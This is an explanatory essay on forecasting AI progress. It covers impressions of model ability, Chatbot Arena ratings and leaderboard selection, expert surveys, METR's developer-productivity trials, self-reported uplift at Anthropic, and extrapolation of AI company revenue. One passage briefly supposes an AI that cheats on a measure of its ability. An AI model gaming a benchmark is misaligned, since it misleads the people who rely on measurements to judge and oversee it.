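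Six months later, Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, complained that models were becoming impressive as fast as the optimists predicted but useful only as fast as the sceptics predicted. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he wrote, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It could not, and he concluded that there was more to intelligence and labour than he had realised. He based this conclusion partly on revenue, in effect using economic evidence to correct his impressions. AI companies were not earning trillions of dollars, so he reasoned that his old idea of AGI must have been too narrow.

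Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects superintelligence by 2030 and thinks it could come as early as 2027. He changed his mind in November 2026. Earlier that year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. Progress in mathematics had impressed him most. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 they solved open problems that few people had seriously tried, and then one of the Millennium Prize problems, which took 88 hours.

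These impressions are better than school grades, because anyone can check whether a proof is right, but they still have no common unit. Nobody can say whether the step from the Olympiad to a Millennium problem is larger than the step before it, or where on the list an AI would have to be to run a research laboratory. Instead of a measurement, Patel offers an argument that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics that AI is best at. He says researchers can easily check whether a new method trains a better model, and that persistence and ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields are very useful. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful mathematical questions or opening up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability, and that AI companies need new theory much less than mathematicians do.

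He also cited figures from inside AI companies. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day to over $7,000 worth within one summer. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

Patel's impression of AI's ability to do ordinary work had hardly changed. Later that month he said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not be his video editor, and that AI was still worse than humans at almost everything. But he had revised his view of which abilities matter. He now thinks an AI that is good at AI research could compress all the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into one year, and that AI able to edit video would follow. Cindy Wu objected that defining a measure that an AI can't cheat on is most of the work of building AGI. Patel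 answered that good measures exist, including how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Being impressed by an AI's proofs doesn't help much in deciding which of them is right.

### Millions of votes

One person's impression of a model may be unusual, so it seems sensible to collect many. Chatbot Arena, a public website, does this for chatbots. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning which models they were. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024) explain that they ask for comparisons because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to score answers by the same standard. By January 2024 they had collected about 240,000 votes.

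The site first turned votes into scores with the Elo system, which chess players use for their ratings. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out, the share of votes that model A should win against model B is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, 10^(−0.25) is 0.56, and A should win 1/1.56, or about 64% of the votes. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%. Arena later switched to a related method, the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same S-shaped curve but produces better estimates.

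The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so, as Chiang and colleagues note, adding the same number to every model's score changes nothing. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and no point on the scale represents a human. If next year's best model leads this year's by 100 points, voters will prefer its answers about 64% of the time, but we still won't know whether either model could keep a company's accounts. The organisers could add a human rating by entering human experts as anonymous contestants, but it would only measure how well the experts write chat answers that strangers like.

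Comparisons seem to mean the same thing from year to year, but *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that people became stricter about whether an answer is good enough. The paper looked at how often people chose "both are bad" in 1.26 million Arena votes between May 2023 and August 2024, and included only pairs of models that did not change in that time. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, when the average share was 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that met often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

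The rise also appeared on easy English questions and in each of the seven most common languages, so harder questions don't seem to fully explain it. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than people who had arrived in 2023. But voters did not change their minds about which model was better, since the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024.

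Over those fifteen months, the models on the site improved a lot. Chen and colleagues calculate that an average model from the end of the period would score about 78% against an average one from the start, a lead of roughly 220 Elo points. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site went from 19.4% to 20.6%. Anyone who had asked the public each month whether AI's answers were acceptable would have concluded that AI wasn't improving.

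Their remedy is to keep including some unchanged models and measure the drift on them. This removed most of the drift, cutting the average rise for a model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A forecaster can do something similar by giving an old model and a new one the same question and comparing their answers, instead of relying on memories of how good the old model seemed two years ago.

AI companies want to be at the top of the leaderboard, which creates another problem. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on Arena before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could publish the best version and drop the rest. Every score is partly luck, so the best of many scores will be too high on average even if the versions are equally good. As a check, they entered two identical copies of one model. The copies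 scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ended up between them. (Several of the team work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge.)

The site's operators disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error, and that the critics had picked an arbitrary spread of scores for their simulation. By the operators' analysis, testing 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage disappears as new votes come in. They promised to mark a model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 fresh votes if the company had tested more than ten versions at once. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by an earlier reply from the operators because he thought it skipped the main point about companies choosing their best result.

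The effect on forecasts depends on whose estimate is right. The critics' simulations gave gains of about 50 points in one version and 100 in another, while the operators' figure is 11. The average model in Chen and colleagues' data gained about 15 points a month, so 100 points is nearly seven months of progress and 11 points is less than one month. Even a 100-point error would hardly affect a five-year trend, but it could easily make one new model look like a breakthrough.

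Voters may also reward style. In April 2025 Meta's Maverick model rose to second place, and people who tried the public version could not see why. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, this may have been because Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". Surge AI, which has a commercial interest because it sells human evaluations of AI, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It said voters had chosen answers that looked competent over answers that were correct. Chiang and colleagues, however, had found that the public's votes agreed well with those of experts. These findings could both be true if they came from different kinds of question. Arena now also publishes ratings that adjust for length and formatting.

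### Surveys of experts

AI researchers know far more about AI than most Arena voters, but their forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. The 2023 survey gave 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. An earlier survey had a similar gap, with medians of 45 years for all tasks and 120 years for all jobs, according to *Do AI Experts Exist?* (Peter, 2017), a post on an investor's blog. Peter was baffled by the idea that machines might do every task better and more cheaply than people for 75 years and still be unable to take over every occupation. He suggested that some occupations consist mostly of having status.

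Slow adoption can explain part of the gap, but even factories took only a few decades to benefit from electrification. It seems more likely that many respondents pictured different futures when answering the two questions. They may have imagined a very capable machine when asked about tasks and people they knew at work when asked about jobs. In the earlier survey, researchers in Asia also expected both milestones much sooner than researchers in North America did, although both groups presumably read the same papers.

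Between the two surveys, the median for all tasks moved from about the early 2060s to 2047, and the median for all jobs from the 2130s to 2116. The later respondents had seen GPT-4 but no useful coding agent, so their dates are weak evidence of what researchers believe now. The evidence for current views is mostly individual forecasts, which vary as widely as Kokotajlo's and Erdil's. In the debate Patel hosted between them, Erdil also predicted that by 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on the online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Specific predictions like these are more useful than a distant median because anyone can check them in a year.

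### Uneven abilities and weaker judges

A person who is brilliant at physics can usually also learn to file expenses. We can easily assume the same of AI without noticing, but the assumption fails. A system that solves Millennium Prize problems but can't edit a podcast doesn't correspond to any school grade, and an average of its abilities would describe none of them well.

Comparing AI with a typical person also misleads forecasters. Patel argued in December 2025 that the top few per cent of people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work. An AI that seems as clever as the median office worker will therefore earn less than expected. Once AI matches the best people, its effects may be explosive, and observers used to disappointing results may underestimate it.

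How smart a model seems also depends on which questions people ask it. People like to test AI with problems that are hard for humans, and developers concentrate on skills they can test and sell. Patel described a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a certain kind of cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because the biologist does a hundred such things and nobody has to build a training programme for each one. If a company trains its model on exactly the tasks that impress people, the model will seem to improve faster than it does across a whole job.

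Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, the win rate on Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the models improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that the test used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it doesn't show that ratings from human voters would rise as much. The test still shows that a model can get much better at one kind of question without getting much better in general.

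A newer problem is that AI may be better at a subject than the person judging it. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 right. At first the organisers thought it had made several more mistakes, but when they checked with the specialists who had written those problems, they found subtle errors in the official solutions, and all of Astra's disputed answers were correct.

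Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 6 questions in every 100. A model that is right 70% of the time loses about 4 marks to the faulty key and 30 to its own mistakes, so the key hardly matters. A model that is right 98% of the time loses about 6 marks to the key and only 2 to its own mistakes, so about three-quarters of its apparent errors come from the key. Even a perfect model would score only 94%, and examiners who trusted the key would think that progress had stopped.

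In physics, specialists could at least settle the matter by rechecking the calculation. The abilities that Chandra and colleagues think AI still lacks are harder to check. In their experience, when a problem proves too hard, agents are not good at switching to a simpler one that is equally interesting. When asked for new problems, agents dwell on details that physicists find dull. The team says it cannot quantify this and that other researchers may have had different experiences. If agents did develop good taste in problems, physicists might take years to agree that they had.

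### What impressions catch early

Impressions can still tell a forecaster a lot. Anyone with access to a new model can form one on the day it comes out, long before a customer has signed a contract. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel argued, despite his own doubts, that some pessimists were too pessimistic because they had never tried the best models in the field they knew best. In June 2025, months before coding agents became widely popular, he had given one of them, Claude Code, a vague description of a program and got back a working application ten minutes later.

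Judging models by how smart they seem also captures abilities that bring in almost no money. Very few people buy proofs of famous conjectures, so sales figures would never have shown AI going from unreliable arithmetic to a Millennium Prize problem in three years. Running Astra with web access on all 50 of the physics problems cost $116, a price that would have told an economist little about work a physicist would have valued at up to 50 days of expert labour.

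Several of Hanson's respondents also noticed when progress sped up, though the percentages they gave were a poor guide. Dollar reported acceleration in robotic grasping in 2014. In 2016 Henry Kautz said that language processing had come only 10% of the way in 20 years but had clearly sped up in the last five, and Jeff Legault said much the same about robotics. With Kautz's 10%, the formula still gives another 180 years. The formula leaves out his remark about the last five years, which was a much better clue to what happened next.

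## Experiments that compare felt and measured speed-ups

Researchers can check programmers' impression that AI has made them faster by timing their work with and without it. When METR did this in 2025, a group of experienced programmers believed that AI had sped them up, but it had slowed them down.

### METR's 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who each had experience with a large open-source project, five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task.

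The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took two hours on average. When they could use AI, most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models. They reported how long each task took, including time spent on corrections after another programmer reviewed the work, and most recorded their screens.

The table converts each result into uplift by dividing the time without AI by the time with it.

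| | Effect of AI on time per task | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 1.64x |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 1.32x |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 1.25x |
| Measured | 19% more | 0.84x |

The measured figure is uncertain because there were so few developers. Its 95% confidence interval is from 2% more time to 39% more. But the figure is far from what the developers believed, and their beliefs had barely changed after months of using the tools.

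The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, and their predictions for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). But they misjudged how much difference AI made. The screen recordings suggest a possible reason. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and checking the AI's output. Some said the work took less effort, which may well have made it feel shorter.

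Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from the slowdown. The developers knew their projects very well, the projects averaged over a million lines of code, and AI slowed people down more on the tasks they knew best. Other trials had found large gains in easier conditions. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 trial in which 95 freelance programmers were hired to build the same small, basic web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding tool, finished 56% faster. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at Google that timed 96 engineers on a more complex task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

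The Copilot users underestimated the benefit, since their estimates averaged only about 35%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). But *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks, so task difficulty alone doesn't predict whether people will overestimate or underestimate them. A forecaster who hears that a team feels 30% faster therefore has no standard correction to apply.

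### Why the follow-up probably measured too little

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as an unreliable signal. The data cover 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% (a 1.22x speed-up) for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, and by 4% (1.04x) for the 47 newcomers. Both confidence intervals include a slowdown of up to 9%.

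The real uplift was probably higher than measured, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were missing from the study. Many developers would not join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

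Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. This cuts the total from 100 hours to 72.5, a speed-up of 1.38x. If the developer keeps the three best tasks out of the experiment, the researchers see 70 hours fall to 66.5 and report 1.05x. Accurate timing and random assignment don't prevent this, because the developer removes those tasks before the rest are assigned.

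It was harder to tell whether other problems raised or lowered the measured speed-up. METR (2026) had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some developers regardless of what they thought of AI. People running several agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reweights the same data to estimate how much the missing tasks could matter. Using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour large gains, it finds a speed-up of about 20%, compared with 6% overall. But reweighting can't account for the kinds of tasks that nobody submitted, such as a 20-hour job that never entered the trial.

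There is little newer experimental evidence. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review from August, describes a trial published by Anthropic in January, in which junior engineers were only marginally faster with AI and learned less. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving everyone fixed tasks. It could also randomize by developer instead of by task, which would stop developers from choosing tasks strategically but would make even more of them refuse to take part. As AI improves, developers must be paid more to work without it, so these trials are becoming harder to run at the time when forecasters most want the results.

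### What Anthropic's staff reported

Forecasters lack good experiments, so they have turned to asking people. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic employees estimated coding uplift at 1.25x in one survey and at 4x in another seven months later. METR's developers also believed they had a 1.25x uplift in 2025, when AI was actually slowing them down.

The part that AI adds, uplift minus one, rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. That is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. The forecasters lengthen the doubling time to about three and a half months because the later survey concerned Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend. They accept that employees probably exaggerate, but argue that the trend holds unless the exaggeration has been growing.

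That is right for one kind of constant bias. If employees always triple the part that AI adds, the true uplift went from 1.08x to 2x. The level is far lower than reported, but the added part still grew twelvefold. Other biases do different things to the trend:

| How employees report | True uplift at first | True uplift after seven months | Doubling time of the added part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurately | 1.25x | 4x | 2.0 months |
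| Always triple the added part | 1.08x | 2x | 2.0 months |
| Always overstate total uplift by a fifth | 1.04x | 3.33x | 1.2 months |
| Accurately at first, then triple the added part | 1.25x | 2x | 3.5 months |

The bias is also constant in the third row, but the true trend is steeper than the reported one because a small exaggeration makes up most of the first figure and little of the last. If Anthropic's staff had started out as wrong as METR's developers, who felt a 1.25x speed-up when the real figure was 0.84x, the true added part would have been negative and so would have had no doubling time.

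The last row should worry forecasters most, because there are good reasons to think that bias grows as AI improves. People change what they work on when AI makes some tasks faster. Suppose a researcher's experiments used to fill a 40-hour week. With AI they take 20 hours, and she doesn't have the computing power to run more, so she spends the other 20 having AI build charts and dashboards that would have taken 200 hours by hand. If asked how long the week's work would have taken without AI, she can truthfully answer 240 hours, a speed-up of 6x. But if the dashboards are worth only as much as ten hours of her old work, her output has risen from 40 hours' worth to 50, or 1.25x. With a better model she builds twice as many dashboards. Her answer rises to 11x, but if the extra dashboards are worth only another four hours, her real uplift rises only to 1.35x.

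For this reason, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working 3x as fast but producing only 1.4x to 2x as much value, depending on the wording. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people gave at least two answers of 10x or more. METR could look at the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change.

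The respondents thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. The gain above 1x therefore doubled about every seven months, far more slowly than at Anthropic. This may be because Anthropic's staff have better models and use them more, or because they were answering a different question.

Changes in the surveys could also have produced some of the rise. METR notes that Anthropic's surveys for two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, had fewer than 20 respondents each, while the one for Mythos Preview polled 130 people on the office messaging system. A summary of *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* gives a self-reported gain of 50% from a larger survey of 132 staff in 2025. If the seven-month trend had started from that 1.5x instead of 1.25x, the speed-up above 1x would have grown sixfold, doubling every 2.7 months instead of every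 two. METR (2026) also reviewed the staff survey behind Anthropic's February risk report and objected to its size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer in that survey as a negative answer.

As far as METR knows, its 2025 trial is the only study that has compared survey answers with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure. One comparison can show that a bias exists, but showing whether the bias is constant takes at least two, made some time apart. The Anthropic trend's assumption of a constant bias is therefore still untested.

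### From more code to more research

Even an accurate figure for coding would not say how much faster research goes, since researchers also have to think, read, design experiments and talk to each other. In July 2026 METR's Thomas Kwa published a note on how to convert one into the other. (It gives his own view, and others at METR disagree with it.) His simplest model is the Cobb–Douglas function, which economists often use for work that needs more than one input:

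research output = (code)^b × (other work)^(1−b),

where b is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If AI multiplies the amount of code by M and leaves everything else alone, research output rises by a factor of M^b.

If b = 0.5, meaning that coding used to fill half the working day, four times the code gives 4^0.5 = 2 times the research. Each extra piece of code adds less because the researcher has no more ideas to test than before, so sixteen times the code gives only four times the research. The result depends a good deal on b, since four times the code gives about 1.5 times the research when b = 0.3 and about 2.6 times when b = 0.7.

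Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. With b = 0.5, this gives a research uplift of 2.83x. Kwa also tried cases where code and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other than the simple model assumes, and research uplift stayed between 2.75x and 3.07x. If the two are hard to substitute, researchers would move time away from coding, so they must be coding about 23x as fast to produce eight times as much code, and they gain a lot of time for other work. If the two are easy to substitute, researchers would code nearly all day, and coding about 4x as fast would be enough.

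A forecaster can't work out the uplift from coding speed alone. If coding becomes four times as fast but every project still needs code and other work in fixed proportions, a day's work that was half coding takes an eighth of a day for the coding and half a day for the rest. The uplift is then 1.6x instead of 2x.

The calculation's weakest assumption is that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's rough central figure is that Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, which would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the research uplift to about 2x. Some of the new code, such as the dashboards, is also barely useful. Kwa settled on a research uplift of roughly 2.5x.

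AI progress speeds up by less than research labour does, because it also depends on computing power. Ryan Greenblatt's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by Redwood Research in April, converts one speed-up into the other. It raises labour uplift to the power 0.55 to get the speed-up in research on better methods, and assumes that this research drives two-thirds of AI progress and bigger training runs drive the rest. On these assumptions, writing four times as much code doubles research labour (at b = 0.5), makes research on methods 1.46 times as fast, and makes AI progress about 1.3 times as fast.

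Greenblatt doubted the 4x figure. He guessed, with low confidence, that AI helped Anthropic about as much as if everyone there worked 1.55 times as fast, and he complained that the public could not tell what the survey had asked. Later events suggest that he may have discounted the figure too heavily. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by 1.15x to 1.3x this year, far less than the doubling that METR estimated in November.

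Greenblatt's formula can also be used to work out labour uplift from the speed of progress. If progress has doubled in speed and AI is responsible for four-fifths of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast, which requires a labour uplift of about 4.2x. This is very close to the figure the staff gave in the spring, though they were describing an earlier model. The result also depends heavily on which companies' models are included. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate falls to 1.4x when it includes models from other companies, and the same steps then give a labour uplift of about 2x. Outsiders can't settle the matter from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

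### Feeling faster and finding a model smart

The trials are good evidence against trusting people's reports of how useful AI is to them, even when those people are experts who have just spent weeks using it. They are much weaker evidence about impression-based extrapolation, because METR asked its developers how much time AI had saved them and didn't ask them to rate Claude's intelligence or compare it with an earlier model. The time saved depends on the model's ability, but also on how well the developers knew their code, how long they spent checking, and how high their project's standards were.

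Becker and colleagues had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution for these same projects, but left out documentation and tests or broke style rules. A developer could easily have been right to think the model a capable programmer but wrong about how it affected their speed, because they might have lost time fixing its code.

To test impressions of intelligence, researchers would have to ask people to judge several generations of models without knowing which was which, then compare those judgements with the models' performance on work the judges had not seen. The Arena votes are still the best evidence of that sort.

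Mistakes about usefulness may matter more to economic extrapolation, since people decide what to buy partly by how much they think it helps. Most of METR's developers kept using Cursor after a trial in which AI had slowed them down. In the 2026 survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month.

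## Extrapolating the revenue of AI companies

Customers may misjudge how much AI helps them, but their spending still gives forecasters a figure to extrapolate. The waiting-time formula turns it into a date, with the revenue expected of human-level AI as the target:

years to go = ln(target ÷ current revenue) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

### From a sales figure to a date

AI companies usually report a *run rate*, which is recent revenue (usually one month's) scaled up to a full year. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that seem to account for most of the market for the best models.

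| Date | Combined run rate | Growth since the previous row, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1x |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7x |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5x |

Forecasters often set the target at $100 trillion, which is most of what the world economy now produces in a year. That is 952 times the August figure. If revenue triples every year, it reaches the target in 6.2 years (ln 952 / ln 3 = 6.86 / 1.10).

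| Yearly growth | Years to $100 trillion | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 9.9 | Mid 2036 |
| 3x | 6.2 | Late 2032 |
| 4.1x | 4.9 | Mid 2031 |
| 7.5x | 3.4 | Start of 2030 |

The growth factor matters much more than the starting level. If the two companies had really been earning $80 billion in August, revenue that triples each year would reach the target only three months later. If revenue doubles each year instead of tripling, it reaches the target almost four years later.

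The growth rate is also harder to estimate because it changes. Suppose revenue triples in the first year, then grows by factors of 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1.3 in the next four.

| Years after August 2026 | Steady tripling | Fading growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $315 billion | $315 billion |
| 2 | $945 billion | $788 billion |
| 3 | $2.8 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| 4 | $8.5 trillion | $2.4 trillion |
| 5 | $25.5 trillion | $3.1 trillion |

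After five years, annual revenue is a quarter of today's world output on one path and about $3 trillion on the other. If growth then stays at 1.3x a year, the second path takes another 13 years to reach $100 trillion, in the mid-2040s. But the paths are identical after one year and only 17% apart after two, so an analyst in 2028 might still not know which one the companies were on.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project made a simple extrapolation of the leading AI companies' revenue. It started from about $20 billion, assumed growth of 4.1x a year, and reached $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Revenue then grew much faster than 4.1x a year, and by You and Bye's figures it had also started from a higher level. Even so, restarting the calculation from August 2026 with the same growth factor makes the date only about half a year earlier.

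You and Bye say that annual tripling would "very naively" bring AI revenue to the size of the world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but use it to argue that within six years either the growth will slow or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy.

### Can the growth last?

In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo gave the revenue calculation some weight, but less than his group's own model, which extrapolates from time horizons. A reader thought revenue should get more weight than time horizons, because developers can train an AI to do well on a benchmark more easily than they can make customers pay. Revenue also has a natural end point, the size of the world economy, while nobody knows what benchmark score would amount to human-level AI.

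Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, replied that revenue provided much less evidence than the model. He asked whose revenue the reader wanted to extrapolate, since OpenAI's and Nvidia's would give different dates. The dates can be years apart. OpenAI's run rate tripled in the year to August 2026, from $13 billion to just over $40 billion, and at that pace it would reach $100 trillion in about seven years. Anthropic's grew from $9 billion to $65 billion in the first seven months of 2026, and at that pace, about thirtyfold a year, it would reach $100 trillion in just over two years.

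Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that Huang expects at least $1 trillion in revenue from the company's newest AI chips through 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Nvidia's AI sales have lately grown by about 70% a year. If Huang's figure amounts to $500 billion a year and sales keep growing at that rate, they would reach the target in ten years. Extrapolating the three companies' revenue therefore gives dates of 2028, 2033 and 2036.

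The revenue of companies that sell AI to its users is a better indicator for forecasting human-level AI than the revenue of chip makers. Nvidia's sales depend on how much AI its customers expect to sell later, and many of its chips are used for other work, such as choosing which advertisements people see. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power, including those inside Google and Meta, had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic is harder, and adding their revenues together is a compromise that hides how differently they have grown.

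Lifland's more important objection was to extrapolating revenue in a straight line. Start-ups that grow very fast usually slow down a lot as they get bigger, so a forecaster should expect AI companies to slow down too. To predict when, the forecaster has to consider what AI will be able to do, which is what the revenue extrapolation was meant to predict. The records of past companies don't help either, because none of them grew to the size of the world economy, and a forecast based on them would be that AI companies never will.

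Among fast-growing software companies with sales above $50 million, growth rates have tended to fall by a third to a half with each doubling of revenue. If OpenAI and Anthropic started at 200% growth (tripling) and their growth rate fell by a third with each doubling, they would pass $3 trillion after about six years but need about 41 years to reach $100 trillion. So far they have not followed this pattern, since their combined growth sped up in 2025 and again in 2026. The pattern also comes from companies a thousand times smaller, so it is unlikely to fit them exactly.

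Other critics say that a trend is no evidence about the distant future unless someone can explain what causes it. If a sandwich chain with annual sales of $4 billion kept growing 15% a year, its sales would equal the output of the world economy in 72 years. No one expects this, because demand for sandwiches is limited. An analyst who expects AI revenue to keep tripling must therefore have some other reason to think that AI is different, and the critics would rather assess that reason than the trend.

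There is a reason to expect AI revenue to keep growing, though it doesn't establish for how long. AI could in principle do almost any paid work, so its market has no obvious limit short of the whole economy. You and Bye also describe a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which makes better AI. The argument also gets stronger as revenue rises, because if AI revenue reached $10 trillion and was still growing quickly, there would be few explanations other than very capable AI.

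The same loop is also a reason to expect a slowdown. So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than the world's total has grown, because they started with a small share of that total. Epoch AI estimates that their share was 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. If the two companies quadruple their computing power every year while the world's supply triples, a 20% share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world builds data centres.

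To keep quadrupling from there, the industry would have to more than double its spending on chips and data centres every year. Epoch AI suggests that spending might be about $1 trillion in 2027. Four doublings would take it to $16 trillion, more than an eighth of current world output, and Epoch AI thinks growth like this is possible only if AI is already speeding up the economy dramatically. AI companies could still raise revenue by charging more for each hour of computing or by using computing more efficiently. So a forecaster who assumes that revenue will keep tripling into the 2030s is also assuming one of these things.

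### Progress or diffusion

Revenue can grow because AI gets better or because more people start using AI that already works, which You and Bye call progress and diffusion. The difference matters for forecasts because diffusion slows after a few years, when most of the likely customers have signed up, while progress can open up new markets for as long as it continues.

OpenAI's revenue jumped in 2023, and then its growth slowed. In 2022, when GPT-3 was a niche product for programmers and ChatGPT had just come out, the company took in $28 million. ChatGPT and then GPT-4 raised its run rate to $1 billion during 2023, and growth slowed to about threefold in 2024. You and Bye suggest that something similar may have happened again late in 2025, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made coding agents good enough that many customers wanted them. If so, growth in revenue from coding agents could slow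 soon, as it did for chatbots.

Sales of a single product often follow an S-curve: they start slowly, rise steeply and level off. You and Bye point out that what looks like one long growth curve is often several S-curves added together. Suppose each new product earns 10% of its eventual annual sales in its first year, 50% in its second, 90% in its third and 100% from then on. The first product eventually earns $10 billion a year. A second, launched two years later, eventually earns $100 billion a year. A third, which would eventually earn $1 trillion a year, may or may not follow two years after that.

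| Year | Total sales with a third product | Total sales without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 2 | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| 3 | $19 billion | $19 billion |
| 4 | $60 billion | $60 billion |
| 5 | $200 billion | $100 billion |
| 6 | $610 billion | $110 billion |

Until year four, the columns are the same and sales more than triple every year. An analyst who extends that trend will be right if the third product arrives and badly wrong if it doesn't. The sales figures come entirely from the first two products, so the analyst has to ask the engineers whether the third will work. In AI, the next product might be an agent that can complete large projects alone, or one that can do most office work outside programming.

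Diffusion can also keep revenue growing after AI has stopped improving. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep rising for a while if progress stopped tomorrow. They also think that if AI improves for another year and the two companies pass $300 billion in revenue, AI will eventually be a trillion-dollar industry even if it never improves again. In that case, the growth from $300 billion to $1 trillion would not be a sign of approaching human-level AI.

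Revenue growth can come from diffusion or from better models, and companies could separate the two with figures they rarely publish. If sales of an unchanged model keep rising, that growth comes from diffusion. If existing customers spend much more in the month when a better model comes out, most of the increase comes from progress. Outsiders have to guess from total revenue, which combines spending by new and existing customers and the effects of better models and lower prices.

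### What sales figures count and what they miss

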